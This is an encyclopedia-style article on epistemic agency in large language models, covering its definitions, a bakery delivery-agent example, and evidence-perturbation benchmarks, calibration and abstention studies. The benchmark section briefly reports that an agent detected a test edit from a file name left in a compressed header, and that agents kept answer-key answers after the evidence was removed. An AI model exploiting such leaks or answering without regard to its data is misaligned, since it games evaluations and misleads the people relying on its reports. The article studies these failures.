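# Epistemic agency in large language models

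## What epistemic agency means for a language model

Epistemic agency is the capacity to direct one's own pursuit of knowledge by noticing what one does not know, deciding what to find out, asking for it, checking it, and changing one's mind. Philosophers developed the idea for human beings, largely in arguments over whether people are responsible for what they believe. Artificial intelligence researchers have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people increasingly give these systems tasks without supplying all the facts needed to do them.

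Suppose the manager of a small bakery asks an agent built on a language model to plan the next morning's deliveries. The agent can read the bakery's records, which list the orders, the addresses, the two vans and the names of the two drivers. It can also look up travel times, send messages and enter finished routes in the dispatch system. One of the drivers must be back by 10:00. The manager and that driver know this, but it appears in neither the request nor the records. If the agent uses only the information it has, it will produce a tidy plan, but that plan may well have the driver still across town at 10:15.

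The agent has to make three decisions that skill at routing does not help with. First, it has to decide what it needs to know, which requires some sense of which missing facts could change the plan, such as the hour at which a driver must return. Second, it has to decide whom or what to ask. Searching the records again or consulting the map service would turn up nothing, so it needs to ask the manager or the driver. Third, it has to decide what to check before the drivers start loading, including whether each route, with time for unloading, ends early enough and whether the routes reached the dispatch system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, describes a similar case in which an agent says it has booked a flight and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

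### The model and the software around it

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its numerical settings, called parameters, come from training on text. Training also leaves a great deal of information about the world in the parameters, and users can retrieve it by asking questions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls this information parametric knowledge. The parameters may well contain the fact that city traffic is heavy at half past eight, but they cannot contain the bakery driver's 10:00 limit, which concerns one person on one morning and appeared in no training text. That fact can reach the model only through its context, the text it receives when someone uses it.

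A model alone has no memory between calls. It answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It puts the request and the records into the context, runs tools and handles stopping. When the plan requires a travel time, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (the map service, say) and its inputs. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is the model and the harness together, repeating this loop until it stops. Many people also call the harness a "scaffold", though Hugging Face prefers to keep that word for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from.

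This arrangement makes it harder to say what the agent decides. If the bakery's harness contains a fixed rule to message both drivers about constraints before every plan, the 10:00 limit will be found every time, but a programmer decided to ask, perhaps months earlier. Anthropic points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and harness working together. The good plan therefore does not by itself show which of them was responsible for it.

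### Competing definitions

In philosophy, epistemic agency usually refers to control over belief. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) adopts the definition that it "concerns the control that agents may exercise over their beliefs", and asks how AI affects that control in people. The paper gives the example of Claire, who grew up among racists, came to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. She can in principle drop the belief, but targeted propaganda, a social media feed without dissenting voices, or easy access to bare statistical correlations can each make that harder, and to that extent diminish her epistemic agency. Coeckelbergh also asks whether an AI system could itself be an epistemic agent, but leaves the question open.

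Some philosophers doubt that even people have such control, because nobody can form a belief at will. Simion's *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* defends the agency of believers against this doubt, but also gives a simpler reply, that epistemic agency isn't limited to belief. Judging, reasoning, wondering and inquiring are also subject to epistemic norms, and they involve agency as much as any ordinary action does. This reply is useful for language models because most of what the bakery's agent has to get right is inquiry. The agent acts when it sends the driver a question, whatever one thinks about its beliefs.

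Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, define epistemic agency more widely, as the capacity to take responsibility for one's own epistemically relevant mental states and for one's contributions to the epistemic environment, meaning the common stock of information and the habits by which people judge it. Marchal and colleagues derive a narrow and a broad sense of the term from this work. In the narrow sense, an agent changes its own epistemic states, for instance by questioning a belief and looking for a better justification. In the broad sense, it changes things outside itself, such as what others know or how a community weighs evidence. If the bakery's agent drops the assumption that both drivers are free all morning, it exercises epistemic agency in the narrow sense. If it then enters the 10:00 limit in the records, where the next planner will find it, it also exercises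 epistemic agency in the broad sense.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, base their definition mainly on the broad sense. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously, without sustained human input, and that shapes the epistemic environment through its actions. Epistemic goals are objectives concerning knowledge, understanding and truth, such as acquiring information and avoiding error. They acknowledge a dispute over whether AI systems qualify in the narrow sense, but set it aside because ethics and safety depend on the effects these systems have on people and other agents. They have in mind future systems that run experiments, report news or reorganise archives. This choice is sensible for questions of governance but less useful for telling a careful inquirer from a careless one. An agent that set out to complete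 the bakery's records and entered "both drivers free until noon" without evidence would still have shaped the epistemic environment. Marchal and colleagues deal with quality separately, as a matter of whether the agent is trustworthy.

The definition closest to the workings of a model comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, who describe epistemic agency as "the ability to flexibly construct, adapt, and monitor beliefs about dynamic environments". They picture a cycle. The agent starts from prior beliefs, predicts what will follow from its possible actions, chooses one, and perceives where the outcome departs from the prediction. It then recalls what it did, considers what would have happened had it chosen differently, and updates its beliefs. Over many rounds it may also detect a pattern in the changes themselves, which they call meta-reflection. In the bakery this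 would mean sending out a plan, learning from the driver that it cannot work, going back over the assumptions behind it and revising them, and after some weeks expecting the same limit every Tuesday. (On their tests of these functions, the best models of the time showed rudimentary signs of epistemic agency.)

Li and colleagues locate this capacity in the base model, independent of any particular tool or module. A clear advantage is that the model gets no credit for what a programmer's fixed rule does. But in this cycle the model learns mainly from surprises, and the bakery's agent would do better to find the gap before a surprise reveals it. The definition does not explicitly mention asking or checking, although a system could hardly keep its beliefs accurate for long without them.

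All of these definitions assume that a language model could be an epistemic agent. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects that assumption, arguing that language models simulate the surface form of epistemic agency but lack the operations that would make their judgments accountable to the world.

### Acting in order to know

Much of inquiry consists of actions, which cognitive science has called epistemic actions since the 1990s. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill complete rows. A shape drops one square about every fifth of a second at the start, and faster as the score rises. Despite this time pressure, players made some moves that did not bring a shape to its final place. For example, a player might push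 a shape to the left of the screen and then bring it back. The board is no different afterwards, but the player may have learned or worked out something worth more than the lost time.

Kirsh and Maglio define an epistemic action as a physical action whose primary function is to improve cognition by reducing memory load, mental steps or the chance of error. The primary function of a pragmatic action is to bring the agent closer to its physical goal. Their examples of epistemic action include scouting unfamiliar terrain before choosing a campsite and roughly sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something.

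Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, carry the contrast over to agents built on language models. Epistemic actions, in their version, change the evidence for deciding what to do next, while pragmatic actions change the state of the task. They describe three ways of improving the evidence, and the bakery has a use for each:

- An agent can acquire evidence that it lacks, for example by asking the driver.
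- It can transform evidence that it has but cannot easily use. A list of orders sorted by customer conceals when a route ends; the same orders on a timeline make it obvious.
- It can probe, which means creating a comparison that did not exist before. The agent might plan the morning twice, once with both drivers free until noon and once with an early return for one of them, and see whether the routes differ. If they do, the return time is worth asking about.

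The hardest part of the case is noticing that the driver's return time is missing, because nothing in the records marks it as missing. In the probe, the agent varies its own assumptions, which gives it at least a way to find out which ones the plan depends on.

However, epistemic and pragmatic actions can look the same from the outside. A message to the driver may be a question or an instruction, and a draft route sent with the words "does this work for you?" is partly both. Liu and colleagues accept this, so they want a record of the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and the change the agent expected. They also separate three abilities that a single score would combine: recognising that the evidence is inadequate, selecting an action that would improve it, and using the result. For example, an agent can search diligently in the wrong place, or ask the driver a question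 and then leave its plan unchanged whatever the answer. Their argument is about design and has not been tested by experiment, but separating these abilities helps in interpreting other researchers' experiments.

### A working definition

To cover the whole bakery case, a definition of epistemic agency has to include both control over belief and the conduct of inquiry. The working definition here is the capacity to knowingly direct one's own inquiry and beliefs, including what to find out, ask, check, accept and revise. "Belief" means only a state that guides a model's answers and actions as if something were true.

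"Knowingly" adds the condition that the decision must depend on the system's own estimate of what it knows. The harness with the fixed rule does not meet this condition. One could test for the difference by adding the 10:00 limit to the bakery's records, along with a note that the other driver has no limit. If the agent still asks both drivers every morning, it is following a routine. If it stops asking when the records contain the answer and starts again when someone deletes it, its questions depend on the information it has.

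Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give this dependence a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the agent's estimate, given everything in its context so far, of the probability that it can complete the task by internal reasoning alone. Let α be a threshold between 0 and 1, set according to how much risk is tolerable. Then:

- if *p* ≥ α, the agent goes on reasoning;
- if *p* < α, it turns to an external tool.

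Each new result changes the context and therefore *p*, so the agent must choose again at every step. Wang and colleagues also claim that needless tool use keeps an agent's own reasoning from developing, which could be true only of an agent that keeps learning from experience. The threshold rule doesn't depend on that claim, but it does require a decent estimate of *p*. If α is 0.9 and the bakery file looks complete, an agent might estimate *p* at 0.95, ask nobody, and send the driver out until 10:15.

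Simion's case of George suggests that the overconfident agent has used its epistemic agency badly, rather than shown none. George is able to respond to evidence but fails to do so when women speak. His bad belief is still an exercise of his epistemic agency, though a poor one. Similarly, the overconfident agent acted on its own estimate, which was wrong. The fixed rule gets the better plan without using any estimate.

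Epistemic agency also requires that a system's actions depend on its estimates, not just that the estimates exist. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that answered questions by searching collections of ten paragraphs, two of which held the supporting facts. The experiments replaced some search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions, and recorded at each step how the agent judged the latest result and what it did next. The agents rarely used their own judgments of the evidence to decide when to stop.

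*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* uses a related term, "epistemic competence", for how well search agents reason with and act on external evidence, which is one part of the capacity defined here. Epistemic agency also differs from autonomy, intelligence and consciousness. Autonomy is independence from outside control, which Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count as a separate dimension of agency. An agent can run all night without supervision and never look for information it lacks. Intelligence, which they describe as flexible problem-solving across many environments, may make inquiry easier, but an intelligent agent can still solve the routing problem without finding out that the driver is unavailable. The definition does not require consciousness in the sense of felt experience, only something closer to what philosophers call access consciousness,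 the capacity to represent one's own states and use them to guide thought and action.

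## Why a correct answer does not show epistemic agency

Suppose the bakery's agent assumes, without asking anyone, that both drivers are free until noon, and sends out its plan on a morning with few orders. Both vans are back by 9:40, so the driver with the 10:00 limit finishes on time, and anyone who judges the agent by its plans will count this one as a success. On a busier morning, the same assumption would have made that driver late.

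Most tests of language models judge them by results in this way. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually compares the final answer with a stored correct answer, called the key. The argument against inferring epistemic agency from such a score has three premises:

1. A correct answer can come from the evidence at hand, from recall, from eliminating the other options, or from luck.
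2. All of these routes can end in the same answer, and a score that depends only on the answer is then the same for all of them.
3. Whether a system exercised epistemic agency depends on the route, because it depends on whether the system's own estimate of what it knew guided what it looked for, checked and accepted.

A correct answer therefore does not establish epistemic agency, though an accurate system may still have it. Accuracy is better evidence when other ways of reaching the correct answer have been ruled out. If the drivers' limits changed every morning and the plans stayed within them for a month, luck would be a poor explanation, but a programmer's fixed rule to ask for the limits would still be a good one.

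An encyclopedia shows why the third premise is needed, even though it may seem too demanding. A reader who looks up the boiling point of ethanol gets the right answer every time, but the editors did the inquiry and the book made no decisions. A language model that returns a stored fact is a more complicated case because it has to select the fact that fits the question, but that alone involves no decision about what to find out or check.

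An agent can also exercise epistemic agency and still reach a wrong answer. If the bakery's agent does ask the driver, the driver might misread the calendar and reply that the whole morning is free. The agent would then check its routes against this reply and send out a plan that fails, even though it inquired well.

### Hitting the target and choosing the shot

Sosa (2010), in *Knowing Full Well*, treats belief as a kind of performance and compares it to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as when a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's well-shot arrow off course and a second gust blows it back into the bull's-eye. For Sosa, knowledge in its basic form is apt belief, which is true because of the believer's competence.

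An archer in a competition has to shoot when the turn comes, but a huntress such as Diana also chooses whether to shoot. Sosa calls a shot meta-apt if it takes an appropriate risk through her competence at selecting shots. Skill at shooting and skill at selecting shots vary independently. A hunter who has been drinking may shoot in stormy weather and hit because he is just sober enough and the wind happens to drop. That shot is apt but badly chosen. A well-chosen shot can miss, and holding fire can be the right response to the risk. The best shots are fully apt, meaning they succeed through skill and good selection together. A shot is not fully apt if the huntress assesses the risk correctly but then tosses a coin to decide whether to take it.

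A benchmark that requires an answer to every question puts a model in the position of a competition archer, who does not choose which shots to take. Its scores measure accuracy, and over many questions they give some evidence of skill, but they cannot measure how well the model judges whether to answer. In the bakery example, that judgment is needed to decide whether the plan is ready to send or whether to ask the driver first. Most of epistemic agency lies in such decisions rather than in working out the routes.

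Under Sosa's scheme, a model that correctly recalls a textbook fact may well succeed through a competence, namely memory, so recall is not in itself a fault. Answering from memory is a problem only if the user asked for something else, such as what a particular set of data shows.

### Correct answers by other routes

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for those that replaced the reasoning a problem was meant to test with guessing, recall or search. By their count, GPT-4.1 relied on such shortcuts most, for 44.1% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview least, for 8.2%.

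Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to count shortcuts and compared its judgments with expert labels on 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds. But if those error rates held everywhere, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever shortcuts made up less than about 30% of solutions, and the figures there would be too high.

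A model can take a shortcut and still have good reason to accept its answer. One problem asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product gave the model conclusive grounds for its answer. A count of shortcuts therefore measures whether models used the skill under test, not whether they had good reason to accept their answers.

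Other experiments remove the evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models questions about images and videos without supplying them. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks, and often described images they had never received. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. How much accuracy models keep without images depends on the test. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports steep drops on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* when the images are missing.

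### Changing the evidence

Removing the evidence shows how much of an average score depends on it, but not whether a particular answer does. To test individual answers, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark for agents that analyse biological data. Each question comes with files from a published single-cell study, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. The agent writes and runs code on the files, then picks an option.

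For each question, Zhang and Li fixed in advance a reference statistic that identifies the option the data support, such as the cell type in which a gene is most active on average. A single statistic of this kind could decide 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. In four of those the original data turned out not to support the key, which left 18. The researchers then made further versions of the data for each question:

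- With the evidence intact, they only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors.
- To withdraw the evidence, they removed what the answer depended on, for example by deleting a gene.
- To reverse it, they made the data support a different option, for example by exchanging the values of two genes.

The researchers recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the edits, because during development one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. The agents ran in isolation, without web access, and had to state whether the data supported their answers.

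Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it stays the same when the evidence is intact, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence is gone, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. Let E be the original data, W the version with the evidence withdrawn and R the reversed version. Let *a* be the agent's answer on a given version, *k* the key, and *k′* the option that the reversed data support. Flag(W) means that the agent states outright that the data in W do not support an answer. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is then the probability that three conditions hold together:

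EGA = Pr[ *a*(E) = *k* and (*a*(W) ≠ *a*(E) or flag(W)) and *a*(R) = *k′* ]

The researchers measure stability under the harmless edits separately. A strict variant of EGA requires the flag and gives no credit for merely changing the answer.

The strict variant matters because giving up an answer is not always good reasoning. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten models a task in which one candidate lost its priority over the others. When that candidate was still the right choice because it also had the highest score, the models were right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the answer had to change. A system that drops its answer whenever it loses a reason for that answer would satisfy the looser condition on withdrawal.

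Zhang and Li also prove that studying one run on the original data, however closely, cannot replace testing on the edited versions. Two agents can behave identically on the original data and so produce the same complete record of commands, results and final answer. On the reversed data, one agent might switch to the newly supported option while the other keeps its old answer. Only the agent that switches can be evidence-grounded. But an evaluator who has seen only the original run must give both agents the same verdict, because their records are identical, and is therefore wrong about one of them. This applies to both human experts and automatic judges.

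The construction works only if the two agents have read something that the edit would change. An agent that never opened the file cannot have based its answer on it, so the record of a single run can rule out grounding, though it cannot prove it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two language models acting as judges scored an agent's plausible response at 0.85 or higher, although the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on. Two agents could also behave alike on every version Zhang and Li made and differ on another, so a good result on their test makes grounding more likely without proving it.

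### Noticing without acting

One question is which gene marker "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker for these cells. After the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was not in the dataset's list. It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks. Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting, because the agent observed that the gene was missing but did not change its answer.

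All sixteen runs answered this question correctly with the original data. In eleven cases, the paired runs still answered PECAM1 both after the deletion and after the researchers exchanged its values with those of PAX7, which suggests recall. In two more, they still answered PECAM1 after the deletion but switched to PAX7 after the exchange. One would expect this from elimination, since the other options are well-known markers of other cells and an agent can rule them out without measuring PECAM1. In only the remaining three, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, the paired runs flagged the missing evidence after the deletion and switched to PAX7 after the exchange. Evidence-grounded accuracy was therefore 3 out of 16.

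The results for all 18 questions are below, in per cent. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, with three runs per version. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran once per version.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
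| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | – | 67 | 39 |

On average, the three Claude Code agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without any, and their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation between runs does not explain the gap, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after harmless edits, as often as when they repeated a run unchanged. When the researchers withdrew the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs they said the data could not decide the question, but in 84% of those they still gave the answer in the answer key. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original key's answer in 30%.

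Some of this comes from the format, which required an answer. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents never chose it on the original data. With the evidence withdrawn, they chose it in 57% of runs, and the share of runs credited with matching the answer key fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, where the right response is to give a different answer.

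The agents could also follow reversed evidence much better than these figures suggest. In ten questions that named genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the data and text with a meaningless identifier. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents could do the analysis, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have interfered with it. Zhang and Li treat this result as strong support for that explanation rather than proof, because hiding the names also removes other cues.

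Four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, produced the opposite mismatch. In one, Opus 5.5 had to estimate how much the strength of a DNA loop differs between two groups of samples. The true value was 2.40 and it estimated 1.87. When the researchers swapped the groups, the true value became −2.40 and the estimate became −1.87. Opus 5.5 scored zero both times, although its answer had changed with the evidence exactly as it should.

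Language models used as judges did not correct the benchmark's scoring. They read condensed logs of the runs, but they also had the original answer key. The probability that they scored a run that followed reversed evidence above one that did not was only 0.12. Instructing them to grade whether the agent's own analysis supported its answer raised this probability to 0.83.

### How much 18 questions can show

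The sample is small, and the three runs on each question are not independent. Zhang and Li estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. The 95% interval for how often the model follows reversed evidence is 39% to 80% for Opus 5.5 and 52% to 91% for Haiku 4.5, so the table cannot establish that the less accurate model is more responsive. Haiku's lead in evidence-grounded accuracy also comes partly from answers it changed without saying that evidence was missing. Under the strict variant, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

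The main finding is better supported than the ranking. Every model kept a substantial share of its credit without the evidence, and no interval extends below 39%. The effect of hiding gene names is also too large to be easily explained by the choice of the ten questions. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a related result outside biology, in which an agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in a dataset after the researchers had broken every association in it.

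However, the 41% is not an estimate for scientific agents in general. Zhang and Li had to select questions that a single statistic could decide, and many of these concern facts that a well-read biologist would know. Agents that study something new have less to recall. Two of the questions also allow a second defensible analysis, but excluding them only raises the share of runs that follow reversed evidence from 61% to 65%.

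### Is a reliable process enough?

Someone might reply that an agent with 95% accuracy is worth trusting, wherever its answers come from. Reliabilism, a leading theory of justified belief, seems to support this reply. Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief is justified if the process that causes it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking do not. The believer need not be able to give the justification. A person who formed a belief on excellent evidence but has since forgotten that evidence may still be justified, because memory preserved the belief. A model that recalls PECAM1 without any trace of the texts it learned from appears to be in a similar position.

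The objection is correct that recall is not a defect. A biologist who knows the standard marker does not need to rediscover it, and evidence-grounded accuracy does not penalise knowledge as long as the answer responds to the data. But reliabilism does not support judging by answers alone. Goldman's character Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning, and Goldman counts that belief as unjustified even though it could not be false. Justification therefore depends on the process that produced the belief, and a correct answer on one run does not show which process produced it.

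Reliability also has to hold in the cases where people need it. Goldman admits that the theory has no precise rule for how broadly to describe a process. An agent that answers from memory could be described as "recalling well-known marker genes", which is reliable, or as "answering questions about the data supplied", which is reliable only as long as the data agree with what the model learned in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations like the one at hand. A good record on textbook questions is evidence of global reliability, but a scientist with a new tissue sample needs local reliability, which recall cannot provide for a result that nobody has published.

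Goldman amended the theory so that justification also depends on the processes a believer could and should have used. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories are mistaken, but he keeps believing them. Memory is reliable and his beliefs are true, but Goldman judges them unjustified because Jones had good evidence against them and failed to use it. An agent that finds the reversed values in its data and keeps its answer without weighing them seems to be in much the same position as Jones.

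Even with this amendment, Goldman generally requires believers only to recall and assess the evidence they already have, not to gather more. On this view, the bakery's agent might be justified in believing that its plan will work, although it never asked the driver. Goldman also allows that animals and young children have justified beliefs without any beliefs about where those beliefs come from. A reliabilist can thus accept that a recalled answer is justified but deny that it shows epistemic agency, which includes deciding what to find out.

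### When it is reasonable to overrule the data

Keeping an answer that the data contradict can be good judgement. For another question, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, from the rods to the cones in the data. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in the cones, concluded that the column looked mislabelled, and answered "rods" based on known biology. Under the study's measure, this counted as a failure to follow the evidence, but Sonnet 5's diagnosis was essentially correct because the researchers had altered those values.

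Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows when such a refusal makes sense. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that rods is the right answer (odds of 999 to 1), and that one file in a hundred has a mislabelled column. If rods is right, the surprising result appears only if the file is mislabelled, which has a probability of about 0.01. If cones is right, a correctly labelled file would produce the result, which has a probability of about 0.99. The new odds are 999 × 0.01/0.99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of rods. The agent should keep its answer, but its confidence should fall to about 91%. If it had started at 90%, the same data should have lowered its confidence to about 8%, and it should have switched to cones.

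The wording of a question matters too. The hamstring question is about which marker "was used" in a past study, and editing the data cannot change that. An agent that took the question literally would be right to answer PECAM1 whatever the file contained.

But background knowledge does not excuse all of the failures. In most of the runs that kept the key after a reversal, the agents never mentioned a conflict, though they claimed full support from the data in only 13% of them. Reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, should have aroused little suspicion, but the agents followed them in only 67% of runs. Zhang and Li also object that agents questioned only the measurements that contradicted the expected answer.

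Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes reasonable reliance on prior beliefs from this kind of selectivity. Yang gave four agents identical synthetic data under different labels. In the medical task, 20,000 health records linked throat cancer to an exposure that Yang labelled alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or simply X. The agents most often concluded that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol use, and least often when it was labelled vaccination. An unbiased reasoner with different prior beliefs about alcohol and vaccines could show the same pattern. Yang reserves the term motivated reasoning for searching for or evaluating evidence in ways that favour the expected conclusion, and found suggestive signs of it, clearest in the medical task. Even faultless Bayesian reasoning can mislead a user who wants to know what the data alone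 show and cannot see the agent's prior beliefs.

Agents sometimes abandon claims they start with. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave five agents instructions that included a false claim about particle detection, and all five rejected it after analysing simulated data. However, a model may well give up a claim from its instructions more easily than one it learned in training.

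An agent that overrules the data for good reason can report which answer the data support, which answer it believes, and why the two differ. Sonnet 5 did this with the RHO column. The benchmark scored only the chosen option, so this run earned the same mark as the runs that kept the key and never mentioned a conflict.

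## Whether models know what they know, and act on it

The agent that answered PECAM1 after finding the gene missing from its data had good reason to doubt its answer, but gave it anyway. Psychologists who study human memory treat noticing a problem and acting on it as separate abilities. In Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's 1990 framework, thinking takes place on two levels. The object level does the work, such as retrieving a name, and the meta level tracks how the work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops the work.

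A person trying to recall the capital of Australia first has a feeling of knowing, a quick sense of whether the answer is in memory. If the feeling is strong enough, they search for the answer. When "Canberra" comes to mind, they judge how likely it is to be right, then say it, keep searching or give up. Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works, as when a student stops revising because they feel sure of a wrong answer, or knows they haven't learned a chapter well but doesn't reread it. For the bakery's agent, monitoring would be estimating the chance that its plan will work, and control would be using that estimate to decide whether to message the driver.

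Much of the research on monitoring in language models starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They found that large models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, and could often estimate whether their own answers were true. Researchers have since measured confidence in other ways, such as asking models to state it in words or reading it from their internal activity. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreement on how to define metacognition (monitoring and control together) or on whether models have it. Until recently, few researchers asked whether models use their confidence to decide what to do.

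### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be wrong in two ways, which need separate measures. Calibration error is the mismatch between how sure a model is and how often it is right. To compute the usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

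ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

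Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get five right:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.45 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it has the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Model B is far too confident in its wrong answers, but trusting only answers above 90% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who has marked a sample of B's answers can find that rule. Calibration still matters for an agent that has to compare its confidence with a fixed threshold, such as α in the rule from the first section, because it may have no marked answers from which to find a better threshold.

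Real models show the same split. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before and after solving each of 100 problems. GPT-OSS's ratings after solving had an AUROC of 0.87 but an ECE of 0.41. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its ECE was only 0.11. It was the only model to meet the researchers' standards for both measures throughout. These estimates can be unreliable with only 100 problems. Another model, Trinity, solved only 4% of them, so its AUROC of 0.77 depends on about four correct answers.

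AUROC also depends on the questions. Any model can rank its answers more easily on a mixture of trivial and impossible questions than on questions of uniform difficulty. Liu, Gani and colleagues describe a correction from psychology, the ratio meta-d′/d′, which compares how well a subject's confidence tracks correctness with how well the subject performs the task.

### Changing a model's confidence

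In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence by giving them the chance to abstain. They converted 1,000 short factual questions to multiple choice, with four options each. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". The main analyses covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. None of these is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and the instructions asked only for the number of an option.

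In the first of four phases, the models had to pick one of four answers. The researchers took the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer and rescaled it, using a separate set of questions, to match accuracy as closely as possible. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, so it behaved as if it had a soft threshold there.

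GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective, however. Without the option to abstain, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined 566. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, whereas declining the same number at random would have left accuracy about unchanged. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

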